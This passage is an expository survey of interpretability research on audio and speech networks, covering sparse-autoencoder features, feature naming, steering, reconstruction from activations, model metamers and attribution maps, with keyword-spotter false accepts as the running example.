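If the features come from the network rather than from chance in training the autoencoder, a second autoencoder with different random starting weights should find them again. The group treated two features as the same if both were active in more than half of the frames in which either was active. They report that over 50% of features are stable, but for HuBERT the share depends on the layer and on the recordings used for the comparison.

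| Recordings | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 7% | 29% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| Everyday sounds | 7% | 23% | 37% | 44% | 30% |
| Music | 6% | 25% | 41% | 55% | 37% |

Retraining the autoencoder would therefore change most features in the shallow layers, so labelling one of them reveals little about HuBERT. Fewer than 3% of HuBERT's features had a counterpart in Whisper, although both networks process speech.

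The group also tested how cleanly the features separate one speech sound from another. Using recordings of five people saying the names of letters, they ranked the features by how well they distinguished "A" from the other vowels, then removed them in that order. "A" was almost unrecognisable after 1,152 removals, or 19% of the features, while the other vowels stayed recognisable until more than 27% had been removed. That number seems large next to the paper's own comparison with language models, where removing a few tens of features can be enough, although the abstract says that erasing a concept requires removing "only" 19–27% of features. Information about a single vowel is spread over hundreds of features, so no one set of exemplars can show everything the network encodes about it.

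Another of their results is weaker than it sounds. They gave a feature a phoneme label if that phoneme was present in most of the frames that activated it. For 92% of frames in Whisper's last layer and 89% in HuBERT's, at least one active feature had the right label. But dozens of features can be active in a frame and English has only about 40 phonemes, so a frame could meet this standard even if most of its active features' labels were wrong.

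The paper also avoids some of the listening by averaging one-second spectrograms, cell by cell, centred on the moments when a feature was active, so that a single picture summarises many clips. The averages revealed one HuBERT feature that responds to the beginning of speech and another that responds to the end. A keyword spotter trained on one-word clips could easily contain similar units, since nearly every training clip has a quiet stretch before and after the word.

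### Naming features with a captioning model

Nobody can listen to exemplars for tens of thousands of features, so several groups use other networks to describe the features. Wu and colleagues call their version Audio Network Dissection.

1. A captioning model writes a description of every clip in the corpus.
2. For one neuron, a language model summarises what the captions of the most exciting clips have in common, and does the same for the least exciting ones.
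3. The program deletes any point in the first summary that closely resembles a point in the second.

The third step removes traits shared by the whole corpus. If every recording is free of noise, for example, both summaries will mention how clear the sound is, which doesn't help describe the neuron. The researchers tried the method on networks that classify 50 kinds of everyday sound. Each output unit stands for a known class, so its label can be checked. A variant of the method that matches captions to a list of classes named all 50 output units correctly for the most accurate network, but only 58% for the least accurate. Hidden units have no known answer, so the researchers rated the summaries instead, giving them an average of 3.49 out of 5.

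Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, combine captioning with a sparse autoencoder, applied to Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound. They also change how exemplars are chosen. A high average activation may come from a short burst, so they multiply the average μ by the coverage c, the fraction of the clip during which the feature is active:

r = μ · c.

Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 for a tenth of one clip and 0 for the rest, and an activation of 1 throughout another clip. Both clips average 1, but r is 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second. The paper argues that images need this correction less, because neighbouring pixels often belong to the same thing, while a very short piece of audio may not contain a complete sound. On a set of labelled everyday sounds, agreement with the labels (measured by F1, which runs from 0 to 1) was 0.60 with the combined score,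 0.42 with the average alone and 0.45 with coverage alone.

The correction could make the ranking worse for keywords. The burst of the t in "two" is very short, so even a perfect exemplar of a t feature would have low coverage, and a clip with weak activation throughout could easily outrank it. Peak activation seems a better choice for phonemes.

Experts rated the automatic names at 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.13 for names produced without the autoencoder. The pipeline had first selected the features whose exemplars an audio-comparison model scored as most similar, so the rating doesn't describe a typical feature. Each name was also based on just four clips, which could easily share something by chance.

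Captioning models cause a more serious problem for anyone studying words. When Aparin and colleagues used one to name features automatically, it identified features for ringing alarms, birdsong and guitars, but it described a feature that responded to the syllable "ba" as "a man is speaking." Its training data was mainly music and general sounds, and its descriptions left out the phonetic detail needed to study keyword spotters.

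More capable models help, but not enough. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini listen to one-second clips and name the features of a speech generator. They scored the names by how often Gemini rated a new clip that excited the feature as a better match than a clip from another feature, where guessing would score 0.5. Names based on text scored 0.921, and names based on sound scored 0.653. Even 0.653 may be too high, because Gemini both wrote the names and judged the matches. Still, the names included phonemes, laughter, breaths and stuttering, which are much closer to the vocabulary of speech than the earlier captioner's names.

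Das and Hitzler (2026), in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, name neurons without using captions. They measure properties such as brightness and loudness in three-second pieces of music and turn unusually low or high values into tags. A program then searches for the combination of tags that best separates the clips that excite a neuron from those that don't. They use the resulting name, such as "soft and melodic", to predict which new recordings will excite the neuron, then check the prediction. The method can describe a neuron only in terms of its tags. For a neuron that responds to the s of "yes", it might produce "bright and noisy", which would also fit a hissing kettle.

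### Shared properties that may be accidental

Even an accurate name describes only what the exemplars have in common, and the network may be responding to something else in them. Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, give examples from a general-purpose audio network, which learned by predicting masked parts of spectrograms. They did not rank clips. For each neuron n and each class of sound c, they computed the share P(c) of the class's clips that activated the neuron at all, rescaled these shares to sum to 1, and calculated the entropy

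H = −Σ p(c) log p(c).

A neuron that responds to only one of 50 classes has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to all of them has an entropy of log 50, or about 3.9. Neurons with low entropy are considered specific to the few classes that activate them.

They then compared these neurons across two collections of everyday sounds. The neurons for trains in one collection overlapped more with those for wind than with those for trains in the other, probably because train recordings often contain wind. Similarly, the neurons for coughs overlapped more with those for dogs, perhaps because some coughs sound like barks. Someone who listened only to the train clips could easily have labelled a wind neuron as a train neuron. Comparing results across collections can reveal such mistakes. For speech, one could repeat a Speech Commands search on recordings from other microphones and rooms.

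The same analysis found neurons that responded to male or female voices in two separate speech collections, although the network was trained without gender labels. A network of the same design trained on labelled sounds had very few neurons that did this in both collections. Whether a network keeps information about the speaker therefore depends heavily on its training, and Jasper's loss of it in deep layers may be typical only of networks trained to transcribe words.

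A corpus also can't contain sounds that nobody recorded. The Finnish group's command classifier, for instance, labelled thousands of noise-like spectrograms as words, and no search through Speech Commands would have found any of them. *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* acknowledges this limit and suggests activation maximisation as a next step. If the corpus contains only speech, a unit that responds most strongly to a whistling kettle will look like a detector for s. Exemplars are therefore good evidence about which ordinary sounds excite a keyword spotter's units, but poor evidence about the full range of sounds it would accept as a keyword.

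### Switching features off and turning them up

To test whether a feature causes an output or only correlates with it, researchers can change the feature inside the network and see how the output changes. Switching the feature off tests whether the output depends on it, and turning it up, called steering, tests whether it can change the output. In March 2026, *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* still described research on speech and audio networks as relying heavily on observation, but a growing number of studies now include these tests.

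Wu and colleagues switched off every neuron whose description mentioned a given class of sound, about 2,800 neurons at a time. In their most accurate network, the average score for that class fell by 10.7 and the scores for the other classes fell by 6.8. Switching off 3,000 random neurons lowered both by 13.5. The descriptions therefore picked out neurons that mattered more for the named class than for the others.

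Kawamura and colleagues got clearer results with smaller sets of neurons. Switching off 22 neurons shared by anger and happiness, out of nearly 37,000, reduced the network's accuracy on those two emotions, while switching off 22 random neurons had smaller and more scattered effects. Switching off 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz improved accuracy on country and pop, probably because the network had relied on those neurons too much and misclassified other music as classical or jazz.

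The steering experiment in *AudioSAE* is the closest to the problem of false accepts in keyword spotting. Whisper sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain only noise. *AudioSAE* identified the 100 features that best predicted these errors and shifted each one in the opposite direction. False detections fell from 37% to 11% of non-speech clips, while the word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. A shift three times as large nearly eliminated false detections but left Whisper unable to transcribe speech, with a word error rate of 98.4%.

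Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, extended this with a larger test and a broader definition of error that also counts non-speech clips Whisper transcribes with high confidence. The error rate fell from 72.6% to 14.1% in Whisper small and from 86.9% to 27.3% in Whisper large-v3. In both papers a classifier chose the features, so the results show that the features affect speech detection, but they don't test any name a listener or captioner might give a feature.

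Some studies have tested single named features by turning them up or down. Sadov found a feature in Whisper tiny whose exemplars contained "th". When he turned it down while the network transcribed one recording, "th" disappeared from several places in the transcript. Koriagin and colleagues tested more systematically, with 40 voices and ten texts. Turning up a feature named for laughter raised the probability of laughter in the generated speech from 0.015 to 0.791, according to a separate detector. Speech generators are convenient for this kind of test because people can hear the feature's effect in the output, whereas a keyword spotter outputs only a few scores.

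Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, searched three language models that accept audio for neurons that respond both to a sound, such as an angry voice, and to a written description of it. They tested both switching off and steering these neurons, and compared each intervention with random neurons. Switching off the neurons for one task damaged that task before any unrelated one in 10 of 12 cases. In Qwen2.5-Omni, for example, emotion recognition began to fail after about 1,600 neurons were switched off, while the other tasks did not until about 72,000. Steering worked for 42 of the 72 combinations of model and label.

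One of their results shows why random controls matter. When they turned up the neurons for "happy" in Qwen2.5-Omni, the model's output described the speaker as happy for every silent recording, up from 20% without steering. Turning up one set of random neurons also raised the figure, to 45%. Without that control, a similar rise from the "happy" neurons might have looked like good evidence for their label.

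The silent recordings also show a limit of steering. They contained no voice, so the neurons can evidently produce the answer "happy" without one, but this doesn't tell us what in a real voice would normally activate them. A keyword spotter could likewise have a unit that raises the "yes" score when its activation is increased but contributes little when someone says "yes". Conversely, a unit may respond reliably to a cue that doesn't affect the final decision.

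## Sounds rebuilt from a network's activations, judged by listeners

Exemplars show what activates a single unit, while inversion uses a whole layer. A researcher runs one recording through a network, keeps only the activations at a chosen layer, and builds a new sound from them. The reconstruction has to fill in anything the layer has discarded, so the differences between the original and the rebuilt sound suggest what the network no longer distinguishes at that depth.

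Researchers have rebuilt sounds from a network's activations in two ways, with results that seem to contradict each other. One method uses a decoder trained on speech to turn a speech recogniser's activations back into speech, and the speaker's identity and the background noise gradually fade from layer to layer. The other starts with noise and optimises it, without a speech prior, to match activations in the late layers of a word classifier, which produces sounds that people can't recognise as words.

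### Speech decoded from a recogniser's layers

Li, Yuan and Lee (2019), in *What Does a Network Layer Hear?*, used the first method on networks that transcribe sentences. Their main network took an 80-band mel spectrogram and had four convolutional layers followed by five recurrent ones, which carry information forwards and backwards along the recording. They trained one version on 100 hours of clean speech and another on the same speech with added noise. Their word error rates on clean test recordings were 29.6% and 22.5% respectively, so neither version was a very good recogniser.

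For each layer k, they trained a separate decoder Dₖ to rebuild the spectrogram x from the activations hₖ by minimising the sum of the absolute errors,

‖Dₖ(hₖ) − x‖₁.

Griffin-Lim then supplied the phase. Each decoder worked on one frame at a time, because a decoder given the whole sentence could have used the surrounding speech to fill in what the layer had lost.

To measure how much of the speaker's voice remained, the group gave pairs of decoded recordings to a speaker-verification system, which judges whether two recordings come from the same person. The system's equal error rate is its error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. Guessing would give 50%, and the original recordings gave 3.34%. The table shows the rates for the decoded speech. In the noisy condition, the noise was as strong as the speech.

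| Decoded layer | Clean speech, network trained with noise | Noisy speech, network trained with noise | Noisy speech, network trained without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 4.4% | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| Convolutional 2 | 4.7% | 24.6% | 25.3% |
| Convolutional 4 | 7.2% | 28.6% | 29.8% |
| Recurrent 1 | 16.5% | 31.5% | 37.7% |
| Recurrent 3 | 30.0% | 34.9% | 44.6% |
| Recurrent 5 | 48.1% | 46.2% | 48.1% |

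The convolutional layers hardly affected the voice, but by the last recurrent layer the verification system was close to guessing. A verification system might fail only because decoded speech is unlike its training data, so Li and colleagues also tested people. Listeners heard two different speakers, then a third recording, and said which of the two speakers it matched. They mostly chose correctly up to the first recurrent layer and made many more errors after it. The test used only ten sets of recordings per layer, but its results agree with the automatic measure and with the exemplars from Jasper, whose deeper layers had fewer features dominated by one gender.

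The two versions of the network differed most in how they treated noise. From the first recurrent layer onwards, speech decoded from the noise-trained version scored clearly higher on STOI, an automatic estimate of intelligibility. In one example with piano music behind the voice, the music had almost disappeared by the first recurrent layer of the noise-trained version but was still visible in the other version's spectrogram. Training with noise seems to have taught the recurrent layers to remove it.

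It is unclear how much of the fading comes from the network. If the activations don't determine the voice, a decoder trained on absolute error outputs the median, in each cell, of all the voices that would fit. The decoded voices then sound alike, which is what the group hoped to detect. But a decoder too simple to extract a faintly encoded voice would produce the same result. Training a classifier to identify speakers directly from the activations would help separate the two explanations. Nobody asked the listeners which words they heard, and STOI fell with depth in both versions, so the study is much better evidence about voices and noise than about words.

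### Auralised and inverted music networks

An earlier method needs no trained decoder. Choi, Fazekas and Sandler (2016), in *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Music Classification*, studied a network that sorts four-second clips into ballads, dance music and hip-hop with 75% accuracy. They sent one feature's response to a clip backwards through the layers to produce a spectrogram of the parts of the clip that the feature responded to. They then turned this into sound using the phase of the original recording, and called the result auralisation.

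Many features in the first layer responded to the onsets of notes. One third-layer feature isolated the kick drum with very good sound quality, but the group could describe fifth-layer features only as "textures". First-layer filters in image networks detect edges in every direction, but those in this audio network mostly detected horizontal and vertical ones. In a spectrogram, steady notes make horizontal lines and drum hits make vertical ones. Diagonal lines need a gliding pitch, which is fairly rare in music. A keyword spotter might need more diagonal filters, since the formants in a word like "yes" are nearly always moving.

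The kick drum is clear partly because the original recording supplied the phase and the positions of the peaks that the network's pooling layers had selected. Yadav used networks that take raw waveforms, which avoided the need to borrow the phase. Yadav also removed the recovered sounds from the input, and the network's performance on everyday sounds fell drastically, so the recovered sounds contained something it needed. Features learned without labels gave more recognisable sounds than those learned with labels, especially in the deeper layers.

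Mishra, Sturm and Dixon (2018), in *Understanding a Deep Machine Listening Model through Feature Inversion*, trained a decoder for every layer of a network that detects singing. They point out that many inputs can produce the same activations, and that a decoder trained only on squared error returns the average of these inputs, which looks blurred. To reduce the blur, they added a second term to the training error:

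‖x − G(h)‖² + ‖Θ(x) − Θ(G(h))‖²,

where G is the decoder and Θ gives the activations at the network's deepest convolutional layer. The second term penalises a reconstruction if the network itself would process it differently from the original.

The last hidden layer has just 64 units, and the spectrograms decoded from it lost both the harmonics and the timing of the notes. The decoder put the energy at high frequencies for most excerpts with singing and at low frequencies for most without. It had apparently learned to produce a typical spectrogram for each answer. The same could easily happen with a keyword spotter. A decoder attached to its last layer might produce a fairly clear "yes" from little more than a high "yes" score, because it has learned what recordings with that score usually sound like.

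### Noise with the activations of a spoken word

The second method comes from research on perception. In colour science, metamers are lights that look the same despite containing different mixtures of wavelengths, because they excite the eye's receptors equally. A model metamer is a synthetic input that produces nearly the same activations as a natural one at a chosen stage of a network. *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (2019) introduced the idea for image and speech networks. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest study.

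The auditory half of the study used two networks, each trained to classify the word in the middle of a two-second speech clip as one of 793 words or "null". CochResNet50 had the design of a well-known image classifier, and CochCNN9 was a simpler convolutional network with nine stages. In both, a fixed first stage converted the sound into a cochleagram, which is similar to a spectrogram but comes from filters modelled on the inner ear.

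1. Record the activations A of a real clip at one stage of the network.
2. Start from a waveform of very quiet white noise.
3. Compute the noise's activations A′ at the same stage, and the mismatch ‖A − A′‖/‖A‖.
4. Adjust the samples to reduce the mismatch, and return to step 3.

The search ran for 24,000 steps, halving the maximum step size every 3,000. It used no prior, because the group wanted the network alone to constrain the sound. They kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same word as the original and its activations matched the original's better than chance on three measures, with chance estimated from a million random pairs of clips.

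In these networks each stage depends only on the one before, so matching one stage also matches all the later ones, including the final scores. A noise class and a strict threshold, which the Finnish group's classifier lacked, therefore give a keyword spotter little protection against a metamer. If a real "yes" scores 99%, a sound with almost the same activations will also score about 99%, so it will pass any threshold that the real word passes comfortably.

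When two sounds are metamers at some stage of a network, the differences between them do not affect the network's activations at that stage. If people's word recognition is invariant to the same differences, they should recognise the same word in both sounds. Feather and colleagues did not expect listeners to find the two sounds indistinguishable. A person can notice that a voice has changed and still recognise the word, and training a network only to recognise words does not require it to preserve information about the voice.

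The group ran each listening experiment on Mechanical Turk with twenty people, after a headphone test and a practice session. They heard 400 clips, some natural and some metamers from various stages, and no one heard two versions of the same clip. After each clip, they typed the word they had heard in the middle, while matching entries from the list of 793 words appeared on screen. This is a far stricter test than the Finnish group's, whose listeners read the intended word before rating how clear it was. Guessing would be right about 0.13% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version, people recognised 86% of natural clips, and the online listeners did about as well.

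Listeners easily recognised metamers from the early stages of both networks, but their recognition fell steeply after that. Metamers from late stages sounded like noise, although the networks labelled them with the same words as the originals. Feather told MIT News that such stimuli have no interpretable features that a person could use to identify an object or a word.

The invariances that people lack must arise in the stages that the networks learned. Poor optimisation doesn't explain the result, because the activations usually matched very closely, and the quality of the match did not predict whether people recognised the metamer. The cochleagram doesn't explain it either, because metamers from the early stages went through the same front end and people still understood them.

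### Why the two methods seem to disagree

Suppose f(x) gives the activations of a sound x at some layer. All the sounds that produce the activations h form the set

M(h) = {x : f(x) = h}.

A decoder trained on squared error returns the average of the sounds in M(h), weighted by how often each occurs in its training data. If that data is speech, the noise-like sounds have practically no weight, and the result resembles speech. The metamer search doesn't weight the sounds and returns whichever one it reaches from its starting noise. If M(h) contains a few utterances and a vast number of noise-like sounds, the decoder will produce speech and the search will produce noise, and both will be correct.

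Imagine a late layer of a keyword spotter that responds only to a falling second formant near the start and a hiss at the end. Nearly every training clip with both would be a "yes", so a decoder would produce a slightly blurred "yes" in an average voice. A search for a metamer that starts from noise only needs to add the falling formant and the hiss, and can leave the rest as noise. Listeners might understand the decoded sound perfectly but hear only noise in the metamer.

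Decoded speech therefore shows which differences between ordinary utterances a layer preserves, which helps in finding out whether a spotter treats different voices alike. Metamers show what else the layer treats as equivalent to a real word, which is more relevant to false accepts. They don't show how often false accepts will happen, because metamers are optimised against the network and everyday sounds, such as those from a television or a kettle, are not. The set of sounds that a layer treats as equivalent to a word can also contain an enormous number of strange sounds that no microphone ever picks up.

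The two studies also used different networks, and listeners judged the speaker in one and the word in the other. A cleaner comparison would apply both methods to the same layer of the same network and have listeners write down the word each time. It would also need to run the decoded speech through the network again. If the resulting activations differ much from h, the decoder has added something that wasn't in the layer or left out something the layer contained.

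### Adversarial training

Feather and colleagues also tried to make metamers easier to recognise by changing how the networks learn. In adversarial training, every training step first looks for the small change δ that most increases the network's error on an example, then adjusts the weights w to reduce the error on the altered example:

min over w of the average of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y)],

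where L is the error for the correct label y and ε limits the size of the change. The usual purpose is to protect a network against tiny alterations that people don't notice.

The auditory networks allow such changes in two places, the waveform and the cochleagram. Training with altered waveforms made metamers more recognisable than standard training did in four of five comparisons. Training with altered cochleagrams made them more recognisable in every comparison, and worked better than altered waveforms in both network designs. Random changes of the same size did not help in this way, so the gain didn't come merely from training on more varied or noisier examples. Many metamers from the late stages were still unrecognisable.

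The experiment did not establish why altering the cochleagram works better, but the fixed front end suggests a reason. A small change δ in the waveform changes the cochleagram by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the cochleagram with respect to the samples. Small waveform changes do not easily produce some patterns of change in the cochleagram, so training on altered waveforms rarely exposes the learned layers to those patterns. Training on cochleagrams that are altered directly exposes the layers to changes in every direction. A metamer may differ from the original clip by much more than a small δ, so its cochleagram can be one that training on altered waveforms hardly covers.

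A network's resistance to adversarial attacks is only weakly linked to how recognisable its metamers are. Across 17 auditory networks, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.63, mostly because the adversarially trained networks scored higher on both. Among those networks alone, there was no obvious relationship. The two measures concern opposite errors, and fixing one doesn't necessarily fix the other. An adversarial attack typically finds a sound that people still hear as "yes" but the network does not, which would be a false reject. A false accept would occur with a metamer that the network treats as "yes", since people may not hear it that way.

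The group also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. Metamers from late stages were hard for other networks to recognise too. The other networks' average score closely followed the listeners' score across 144 stages of the auditory networks. So much of the mismatch with people comes from invariances specific to one network, as the Finnish group's decoder-free spectrograms had already suggested. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these invariances, since it also made metamers easier for other networks to recognise.

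This gives developers of keyword spotters a first test that needs no listeners. They can make metamers of "yes", run them through several other spotters, and play listeners only the sounds that the networks classify differently. The other spotters should be trained on different data, though, or they may rely on the same shortcut.

The group used the 17 auditory networks to predict brain scans of people listening to 165 everyday sounds. Across the auditory cortex, how well a network predicted the scans was almost unrelated to how recognisable its metamers were (a correlation of −0.06), so predicting brain activity could not replace the metamer test.

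Passing the metamer test, however, proves little by itself. A network that merely copied its input would pass perfectly, because its only metamer would be the original sound. The test must therefore be combined with a measure of how well the network recognises words.

### The same test on images

The study also applied this procedure to ten standard image classifiers, and their metamers were not much more recognisable than those from the audio networks. Metamers from the early stages looked like the original photographs, but those from the latest stages often looked like noise, and people identified them at close to chance level. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did networks trained to rely less on texture.

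The percentages for images and sounds are not directly comparable, however. Viewers chose among 16 categories such as "bear", "boat" and "clock". If people truly recognise a share r of the stimuli and guess the rest from n options, the share of correct answers is

c = r + (1 − r)/n.

With r = 20%, this gives 25% for 16 categories and 20.1% for 793 words. Partial information also helps more in the image task. A viewer who makes out wings has only "airplane" and "bird" left, while a listener who makes out a final s still has many words to choose from. Feather and colleagues warn that the 16-way task allows scores above chance even for severely distorted images.

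For one image classifier, AlexNet, the group repeated the search with a prior made of two penalties from earlier work on image inversion. One was a form of total variation, which favours smooth images, and the other discouraged extreme pixel values. People recognised the resulting metamers more often than those made without the penalties. But they recognised metamers from an adversarially trained AlexNet more often still, and natural images far more often than either.

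A smoothness prior can't close the gap, because it changes which member of M(h) the search finds but not the set itself. The noise-like images still produce the same activations. Smooth images can also be unrecognisable, so many of the smoothest members may not look like the original object. Adversarial training does change the set, because it changes f.

The penalties also made it harder to match the original activations. At the first stage, only 2 of 400 metamers made with the strongest smoothness penalty matched closely enough to count, so the group had to use weaker penalties in the early stages. They did not repeat the experiment with sound, and note that it isn't obvious which regulariser to use there.

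Many networks shrink their activations by keeping only some positions, without first smoothing away detail that is too fine for the coarser grid. This detail then shows up as false coarse patterns. A version of AlexNet designed to reduce this problem had metamers that were much more recognisable at intermediate stages, but hardly more so at the final stages. Keyword spotters often shrink their activations in the same way, so the same change would be worth testing on one of them.

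### People and recognisers under distorted speech

Metamers are generated by following the network's own gradient, whereas in an older approach researchers choose how to distort real speech and compare how quickly people and machines fail. Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022), in *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, tested four speech recognisers this way, including a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained to transcribe. The recognisers got about 80% of words right on undistorted speech. The researchers compared the recognisers' error curves by eye with published curves from human listeners.

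| Distortion | Effect on the speech | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | Puts the samples within each short window in random order | Similar: speech becomes unrecognisable at windows of about 2 ms |
| Reversal | Plays each short window backwards | Similar: little harm up to about 50 ms |
| Change of speed | Compresses or stretches the speech without changing its pitch | Similar: compression does more harm than stretching |
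| Mosaic | Averages blocks of time and frequency, like pixelating a picture | Similar: less harmful than reversal over the same length of time |
| Chimaera | Combines the loudness contours of speech with the fine structure of noise, or the reverse | Similar dependence on the number of frequency bands |
| Interruption | Covers part of the speech with noise or replaces it with silence | Mixed: the recognisers differ, and wav2vec 2.0 is closest to people |
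| Repackaging | Compresses each stretch of speech and adds silence after it | Different: people recover and none of the recognisers do |

The similarities are striking because nobody trained the recognisers on shuffled or reversed speech. But Adolfi and colleagues point out that the curves may reflect where the information lies in the speech signal. Any system that relies on that information will fail when a distortion destroys it, however the system works internally, so the similarities don't prove that the recognisers process speech as people do.

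Repackaging avoids this problem because it moves information around without removing any. When a program compresses speech to a third of its length, people find it hard to follow. If the program then cuts the compressed speech into 40-millisecond pieces and puts 80 milliseconds of silence after each one, the original pace returns and people understand much more, although the speech within each piece is still just as fast. With longer silences, people understand less again. But the recognisers got steadily worse as the silences grew, even at the length that restored the original pace, in every combination of settings the group tried.

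The silences may help people by restoring the rhythm of loudness that listeners use to find syllables, or by letting the speech align with rhythms in the brain. Another theory is that people analyse speech over short and long stretches at once and rely on the long ones when the short ones are distorted. The group argues that the recognisers lack all of these mechanisms, and that more training data or larger networks would not supply them. The claim about data and size is less secure, because the experiment tested only four trained networks and retrained none of them on repackaged speech.

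Repackaging reveals a human invariance that the recognisers lack, while metamers show that networks also have invariances of their own. Both results are consistent with the agreement on the other distortions. Feather and colleagues note that networks often behave like people on natural or nearly natural stimuli, but diverge on stimuli far from their training data, particularly those derived from the networks themselves. A keyword spotter could cope with noise, fast speech and unfamiliar voices much as a person does, and still accept sounds that no person would call "yes".

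### Newer work on metamers

Most of the follow-up work has not repeated the listening test. In *Musical Metamerism with Time-Frequency Scattering*, Lostanlen and Han (2024) make metamers of music from a fixed set of filters instead of a trained network. Averaging makes the filters' output insensitive to small shifts in time and pitch, so the researcher knows roughly which invariances to expect before listening. They describe a metamer as a sound that people can't tell from the original, but their report doesn't test this with listeners.

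Other researchers have extended the method beyond sight and sound to networks that process graphs, which consist of items and the links between them (*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, 2025).

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried to remove the peculiarities of individual networks by optimising one image to match the activations of several, switching to the next network every ten steps. Other networks recognised about 42% of these images on average, whereas they usually recognise fewer than 20% of late-stage metamers. Groups of convolutional networks worked well. Groups of standard transformers, a newer kind of image network, produced images that looked unnatural and were hard to recognise.

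This result supports the idea that the strangest invariances belong to single networks, though some improvement was to be expected. An image that matches several networks has to belong to the intersection

M₁ ∩ M₂ ∩ M₃ ∩ …,

which always contains the original photograph and can only shrink as the group grows. In the end the search may simply be reconstructing the photograph. Some of the images, made with groups of adversarially trained networks, did look like precise reconstructions. The study relied on other networks and automatic measures of image quality, so it doesn't tell us how much people's recognition improved. The same procedure would be cheap to run on a group of small keyword spotters, and listeners could then say whether the shared metamers contain the word.

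A more basic objection is that every recognition system, including each person's hearing, may have its own strange invariances, accepting some noise-like sounds that no other system would. Feather and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out, since making a human metamer would require access to the responses inside a person's brain. They mainly argue that the problem doesn't seem to be an unavoidable part of recognition, because changes in training and design greatly reduced it in networks. They also suggest that the brain may represent the word and the speaker's voice separately, rather than discarding the voice to recognise the word. Far fewer sounds would then produce identical responses.

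Brain imaging now offers a rough version of the missing experiment. *Deep sound synthesis matched to brain activity* (2026) used a neural network to synthesise sounds from activity patterns in the human auditory cortex. The sounds were acoustically unlike natural speech and music, yet they produced similar categorical responses to those natural sounds, both in the cortex and in listeners' behaviour. *From Predefined Auditory Stimuli to Brain-Guided Generative Auditory Neuroscience* proposes going further by starting with a sound that reliably produces a certain brain response and searching for others that produce the same response.

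These experiments weaken the assumption that only networks group natural and unnatural sounds together. But a brain scan records far less detail than a network's activations, and the neural network used in the synthesis may have caused some of the strangeness. The categories were also very broad. Telling speech from music takes much less information than identifying one word among 793, and a listener could well class a sound as speech without making out any words.

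## Which parts of a real utterance the decision depends on

Attribution methods score how much each part of a recording contributed to the network's output. Metamers don't show this, only which other sounds the network accepts in place of a real word. Because the recording already exists, attribution needs neither a starting point nor a prior, but its result applies only to that recording. Activation maximisation instead searches for a sound that strongly activates the network, possibly one that nobody would ever make.

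### Gradients and masks

The simplest attribution method computes the same gradient as activation maximisation but leaves the input alone. For each cell of a spectrogram x,

R[m, n] = |∂h/∂x[m, n]|

measures how much the score h would change if that cell changed slightly. Plotted in colour over the spectrogram, these values make a heat map, also called a saliency map.

Changing a sound slightly can have a different effect from removing it. If the network's response to the s of "yes" has levelled off, a little more or less hiss makes no difference and the gradient is zero, even if removing the hiss would sharply lower the network's output. A method called integrated gradients fades the recording in from silence and averages the gradients along the way. The scores it produces add up to the difference between the network's output for the recording and its output for silence.

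Masking methods remove part of the recording and measure how far the score falls, so they can miss a cue if another cue can replace it. Suppose a spotter accepts "yes" whenever it detects either the vowel or the hiss. Removing only one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. Researchers therefore often mask many regions at random and compare the average score with and without each region. If each sound is present half the time, adding the vowel raises this spotter's average score from 0.5 to 1. In a stricter spotter that needs both sounds, adding the vowel raises the average from 0 to 0.5. Both increases are 0.5, so the two heat maps are identical, although the first spotter would accept far more wrong words. Telling the spotters apart requires the score for each combination of sounds.

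### Relevance maps of spoken digits

Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, applied attribution to single words. They recorded AudioMNIST, a set of 30,000 spoken digits from 60 people in quiet offices. A network given spectrograms identified 95.8% of the digits, and one given waveforms identified 92.5%. The task is close to keyword spotting, but without background noise or unknown words.

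Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the output score and distributes it backwards through the network. If unit j has relevance Rⱼ, and unit i in the layer below contributed zᵢⱼ to its activation, then unit i receives

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) Rⱼ.

A unit that supplied 30% of another unit's activation gets 30% of its relevance.

The maps for "zero" and "one" highlighted different areas, but the group had difficulty linking these areas to phonemes. They had more success with networks trained to tell male speakers from female ones. In the spectrogram network, most of the relevance was at low frequencies, which suggested that it used the pitch of the voice and its lowest harmonics. To test this, they stretched or squeezed the frequency axis so that men's harmonics fell roughly where women's usually do, and vice versa. Accuracy fell to 20.3%, so the network gave the opposite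 answer about 80% of the time. This is good evidence that the network relied on the position of these frequencies, although the change moved the formants as well as the pitch.

For the waveform network, they set 1% of each recording's samples to zero. Digit accuracy fell to 92% when they chose the samples at random, to 85% when they chose the loudest, and to 77% when they chose the most relevant. The relevance scores were therefore better than loudness at identifying the samples the network depended on. However, setting loud samples to zero also adds clicks, which may have caused some of the errors. They had also reduced the recordings to 8,000 samples a second, which removes everything above 4,000 Hz, including most of the hiss in "six", so the maps couldn't have shown whether a network would use that part of the sound.

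### Averages over many utterances

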